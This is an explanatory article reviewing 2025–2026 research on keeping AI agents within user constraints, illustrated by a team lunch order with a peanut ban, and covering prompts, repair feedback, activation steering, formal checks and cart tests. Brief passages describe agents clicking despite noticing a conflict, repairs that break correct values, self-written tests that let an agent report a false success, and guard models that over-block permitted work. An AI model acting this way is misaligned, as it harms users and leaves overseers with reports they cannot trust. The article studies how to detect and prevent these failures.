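A prompt can also include a warning about negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, had older open models judge whether about 90,000 sentences were true or false. Their prompts included either a warning or a role, such as "You are an expert in analysing negations in sentences". One warning listed negative words, and another mentioned distractors (words that make a sentence nonsensical).

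| Model | No addition | Warning: distractors | Warning: negative words | Role: linguist | Role: negation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |

The largest gain was about three percentage points, and every addition made Qwen1.5 1.8B worse. Swapping the order of the question and the distractor warning had almost as large an effect, lowering Qwen1.5 1.8B's accuracy by 2.4 points and raising the 7B version's by 2.2.

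Barreto and Jana also report that Granite's accuracy on sentences negated with a distractor rose 25 points, from 7% to 32%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2 Large scored 86% on these sentences without any warning, although its overall accuracy was 50%. A model can apparently do well on them by favoring one of the two answers, so Granite's gain may reflect a change in which answer it favored.

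Prompts that draw attention to a constraint can also make a model apply it where it doesn't belong. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested prompts such as requests to reason step by step or list preconditions. With these prompts, models mentioned the relevant constraint in 84% to 96% of answers, up from 30% to 50%, but they did so whether or not it applied. They improved little where it applied and did worse where the researchers had removed it. The warning about exceptions in the spacecraft test backfired in a similar way.

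Some other prompts look more promising. Telling an agent to ask about missing details before starting worked well on the phone tasks. Repeating the rules during a long task is easy, but Gamage recommended it without testing it.

### Feedback after a mistake

Another option is to tell the agent what went wrong after it makes a mistake. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models on 200 tasks, with an average of seven types of constraint per task. Most of the constraints limited how the agent could use its tools or specified the form and content of its answer, and they weren't personal exclusions like "no peanuts". After each step, a program checked the constraints and gave the model detailed feedback if it had broken one.

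Every model broke a constraint in more than half of the tasks. These are some of the results with reasoning on:

| Model | Solved without any violation | Solved, including after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 18% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, and feedback more than doubled its success rate. The other models each corrected less than 60%, and o3 corrected only 19%. Some violations could not be corrected because exceeding the limit on rounds ended the task, which may have lowered these rates.

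Repairs can also cause new errors. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed correct values while fixing something else. Similarly, an agent that takes the peanuts out of Mei's noodles could also change Luis's rice, which was already correct.

The feedback in this test came from code that two people, one after the other, had checked against the constraints. An agent that reviews its own work doesn't have this feedback, so it would probably fix fewer errors.

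### Stopping at an impossible instruction

Some requests can't be carried out, such as an order for an item that is out of stock. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave requests like this to agents that operate apps from screenshots. Some requests contradicted themselves, such as an instruction to click the delete button to save a file. Others didn't match the screen, such as an instruction to click the red button when every button was blue. The agent was supposed to stop and report the conflict.

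The researchers tried a feasibility prompt, which told the agent to check the instruction for contradictions and compare it with the screen before acting. They also built ConflictGuard, which combines this prompt with a change to the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the agents responded correctly:

| Model | Method | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory | Contradicted by the screen |
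|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 70% | 31% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 77% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt | 77% | 47% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | ConflictGuard | 76% | 84% | 71% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | None | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Prompt | 74% | 2% | 4% |
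| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | ConflictGuard | 71% | 44% | 67% |

The prompt helped GPT-5 a great deal at no cost to ordinary instructions. It did almost nothing for UI-Venus, a model specialized for operating apps. Some agents noticed the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway, which is the problem that ConflictGuard's other part addresses:

1. The researchers run the model on 300 pairs of instructions for each type of conflict. Each pair has a workable version and a conflicting one, and the typical difference in the model's activations gives a "conflict direction".
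2. They find a "stopping direction" by comparing the activations for a reply that stops with those for a reply that clicks.
3. When the agent receives a new instruction, software measures how closely its activations match each conflict direction.
4. If either match exceeds a threshold, the software adds the stopping direction to the activations in selected layers. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Across five open models, ConflictGuard raised average success on conflicting instructions from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary ones fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The threshold is necessary because when the researchers added the stopping direction every time, success on ordinary instructions fell from 71% to 46% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 77% to 29% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

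A shopping agent often learns that an item is unavailable only after several steps. Huang and colleagues ran a small test of such cases, using 50 impossible tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of them correctly on its own, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. ConflictGuard needs access to the model's activations, so outside developers can't use it with GPT-5 or Claude. It also wouldn't stop an agent from ordering noodles with peanuts for a user who asked for none, because that request can be met.

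### Rules that software enforces

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, checks the agent's tool calls against rules written in a formal language. One rule for a shop's customer service is that the agent must confirm who the customer is before it opens an order. The system keeps a record of every call, its inputs and its result, and the rule becomes a condition on that record:

Every call that opens an order comes after a call that looked up the customer and returned a result matching the order's owner.

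Prohibitions are simpler, because they apply to each call separately. The researchers give this example, which means that no delete command may target the folder "/root":

`Forall(rm(path = p), p != "/root")`

When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C processes it in four steps:

1. It checks that the call has a valid format and that each value has the right type, such as a number.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
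3. It adds the call to the record and uses an SMT solver, the same kind of program that applied the spacecraft rules, to check whether the record can still satisfy every rule.
4. If it can't, the call doesn't run and the model tries again. After too many failures, the model gets an error message.

These are the results on τ-bench's ordinary customer service tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

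| Model and domain | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed, alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

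The 100% scores are less informative than the completion rates, because the software blocks every call that breaks its rules. Completion rates rose in every row, so the blocks seem to have led agents to better actions more often than they hindered them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed a fifth of the retail tasks without breaking a rule. Agent-C enforces the company's policy, which an agent can follow while still exchanging the wrong item.

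### Why a valid format isn't a correct order

Many systems force a model to write its tool calls in a fixed format. In constrained decoding, software rules out every next token that would break the format, so the call is always readable. This prevents missing brackets and invented field names, but it can't detect the error in this call:

`add_item(person="Mei", dish="tofu noodles with peanuts")`

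If a user bans peanuts and the model orders a dish that contains them, the order can still pass a check that its format is valid and the dish is on the menu, because the format doesn't record the ban. Training a model to write orders in plain words makes some errors easier to detect, but it doesn't solve this problem. Developers could limit the "dish" field to a list of peanut-free dishes, and constrained decoding would then enforce the ban. But they would first need a way to turn the user's request into that list, and the mistake could occur at that step.

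A banned-word filter that blocks any call containing "peanut" would stop Mei's order. It would also wrongly stop `remove_ingredient("peanuts")` and allow a satay whose name doesn't mention its peanut sauce.

### Testing the cart before payment

An agent can avoid these problems by testing what it is about to buy. Take the lunch for Priya, Tom, Mei and Luis, with "no peanuts in anything" and "vegetarian for everyone except Priya". Assuming the store labels its dishes, the request becomes three tests:

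| What the user wants | Test on the cart |
|---|---|
| No peanuts in anything | For every item, peanuts = no |
| Vegetarian for everyone except Priya | For every meal, person = Priya **or** vegetarian = yes |
| Lunch for the whole team | Each of the four people has exactly one meal |

The payment tool runs only if all three tests pass. Here is what they do with six possible carts:

| Cart | Result | Is that right? |
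|---|---|---|
| The correct order | Pays | Yes |
| Mei's usual noodles, with peanuts | Stops | Yes |
| Nothing in the cart | Stops | Yes |
| A vegetable satay for Tom with no peanut label | Stops | Only if the sauce contains peanuts |
| A vegetarian meal for Priya instead of her usual chicken | Pays | No |
| The right meals, but with cola | Pays | No |

The third test is necessary because an empty cart contains no peanuts and no meat, so it passes the other two. The last two carts pass because no test checks Priya's usual meal or the drinks. A developer can add those tests, but a test shouldn't require more than the user asked for. For example, a test that required the vegetable curry for Tom would reject other meals that suit him. *Veritas* (2026), a system for writing such checks, instructs its agent to make each one as loose as possible while still separating right answers from wrong ones.

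The tests should use the store's own record of the cart, not the agent's description of it. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user, so an agent can't get past a check by stating that the cart is fine. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule the call broke so that the agent can change its plan.

The timing of a check also matters. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) points out that a check before one action can also detect that the previous action failed. If the agent tried to remove the peanuts but the click didn't register, a check before payment would find them still in the cart. If the check ran only after payment, it would detect the problem too late to prevent the purchase.

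### When the test repeats the mistake

These tests are only as good as the reading of the request behind them. Suppose a model applies "except Priya" to both rules. It would then write the peanut test like this:

> For every item, person = Priya **or** peanuts = no

Priya's usual noodles with peanuts pass this test, and the agent pays. It can then truthfully report that all the tests passed.

Testing a checking program doesn't help catch a misread request if the same model writes both the program and the test cases. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write checking programs from a task's instructions and can test them only on sample solutions they also write. An agent that wrongly believes Priya may have peanuts would include them in a sample cart and expect the cart to pass.

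Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into formal rules, and Qwen3-8B did as well with these as with the hand-written ones. This is encouraging for company policies, because a person can review the translated rules once and reuse them thousands of times. But a lunch request is new each time, and nobody reviews the tests written for it.

A different model could write the tests from the original request without seeing the cart. Suppose the agent and the test writer each misread a clause in 5% of orders, independently. Both would be wrong in 0.25% of orders, so the tests would catch most of the agent's mistakes. But in another 4.75% of orders, the cart would be right and the test writer wrong, which could cause about as many false alarms as real catches. If both models tend to misread the same clauses, the tests catch fewer mistakes. It may be safer to show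 the user the tests in plain words, such as "Nobody gets peanuts, including Priya", and ask them to confirm.

### What false alarms cost

Every check that can stop a wrong order can also stop a right one.

| Method | What it catches | What it wrongly blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about negation | Few errors, depending on the model | Nothing directly, but it can make answers worse | A sentence in the prompt |
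| Feedback from code | Coded constraints, with 19% to 65% of violations repaired | Not measured | More steps, and code for each constraint |
| Feasibility prompt | About half of impossible instructions with GPT-5 | No net loss with GPT-5 | A short addition to the prompt |
| ConflictGuard | 59% of impossible instructions | Ordinary success falls by 2.6 points | Calibration and access to the model's activations |
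| Agent-C | Every call that breaks a formal rule | Not measured separately | Formal rules, and 44% more time with Qwen3-32B |
| Tests on the cart | Any cart that fails a test | Good carts with missing labels | Reliable labels and a correct reading of the request |

ConflictGuard gains about 52 correct responses per 100 impossible instructions but loses 2.6 per 100 ordinary ones. That loss matters because most requests are probably possible to carry out. If all failures are equally bad, ConflictGuard does more good than harm only when more than about 5% of instructions are impossible.

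Using a language model for this kind of check is risky. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a model that judges whether each action follows the policy. It raised Qwen3-32B's compliance on retail tasks from 38% to 77% but cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 10%. The researchers don't report how many actions it wrongly blocked. A check written in ordinary code can also misfire, as one did in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests.

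*Look Before You Leap* (2026) traces false alarms in its own checks to comparisons with incomplete information. Its remedy is to have a check abstain when unsure, which lets the action through. That works for an unfamiliar option in a computer command, but not for a satay with no label showing whether it contains peanuts. There the agent should ask the user or the restaurant, which only causes a short delay if the sauce turns out to be safe. If a drink isn't labelled still or sparkling, the agent could reasonably order it and mention the uncertainty.
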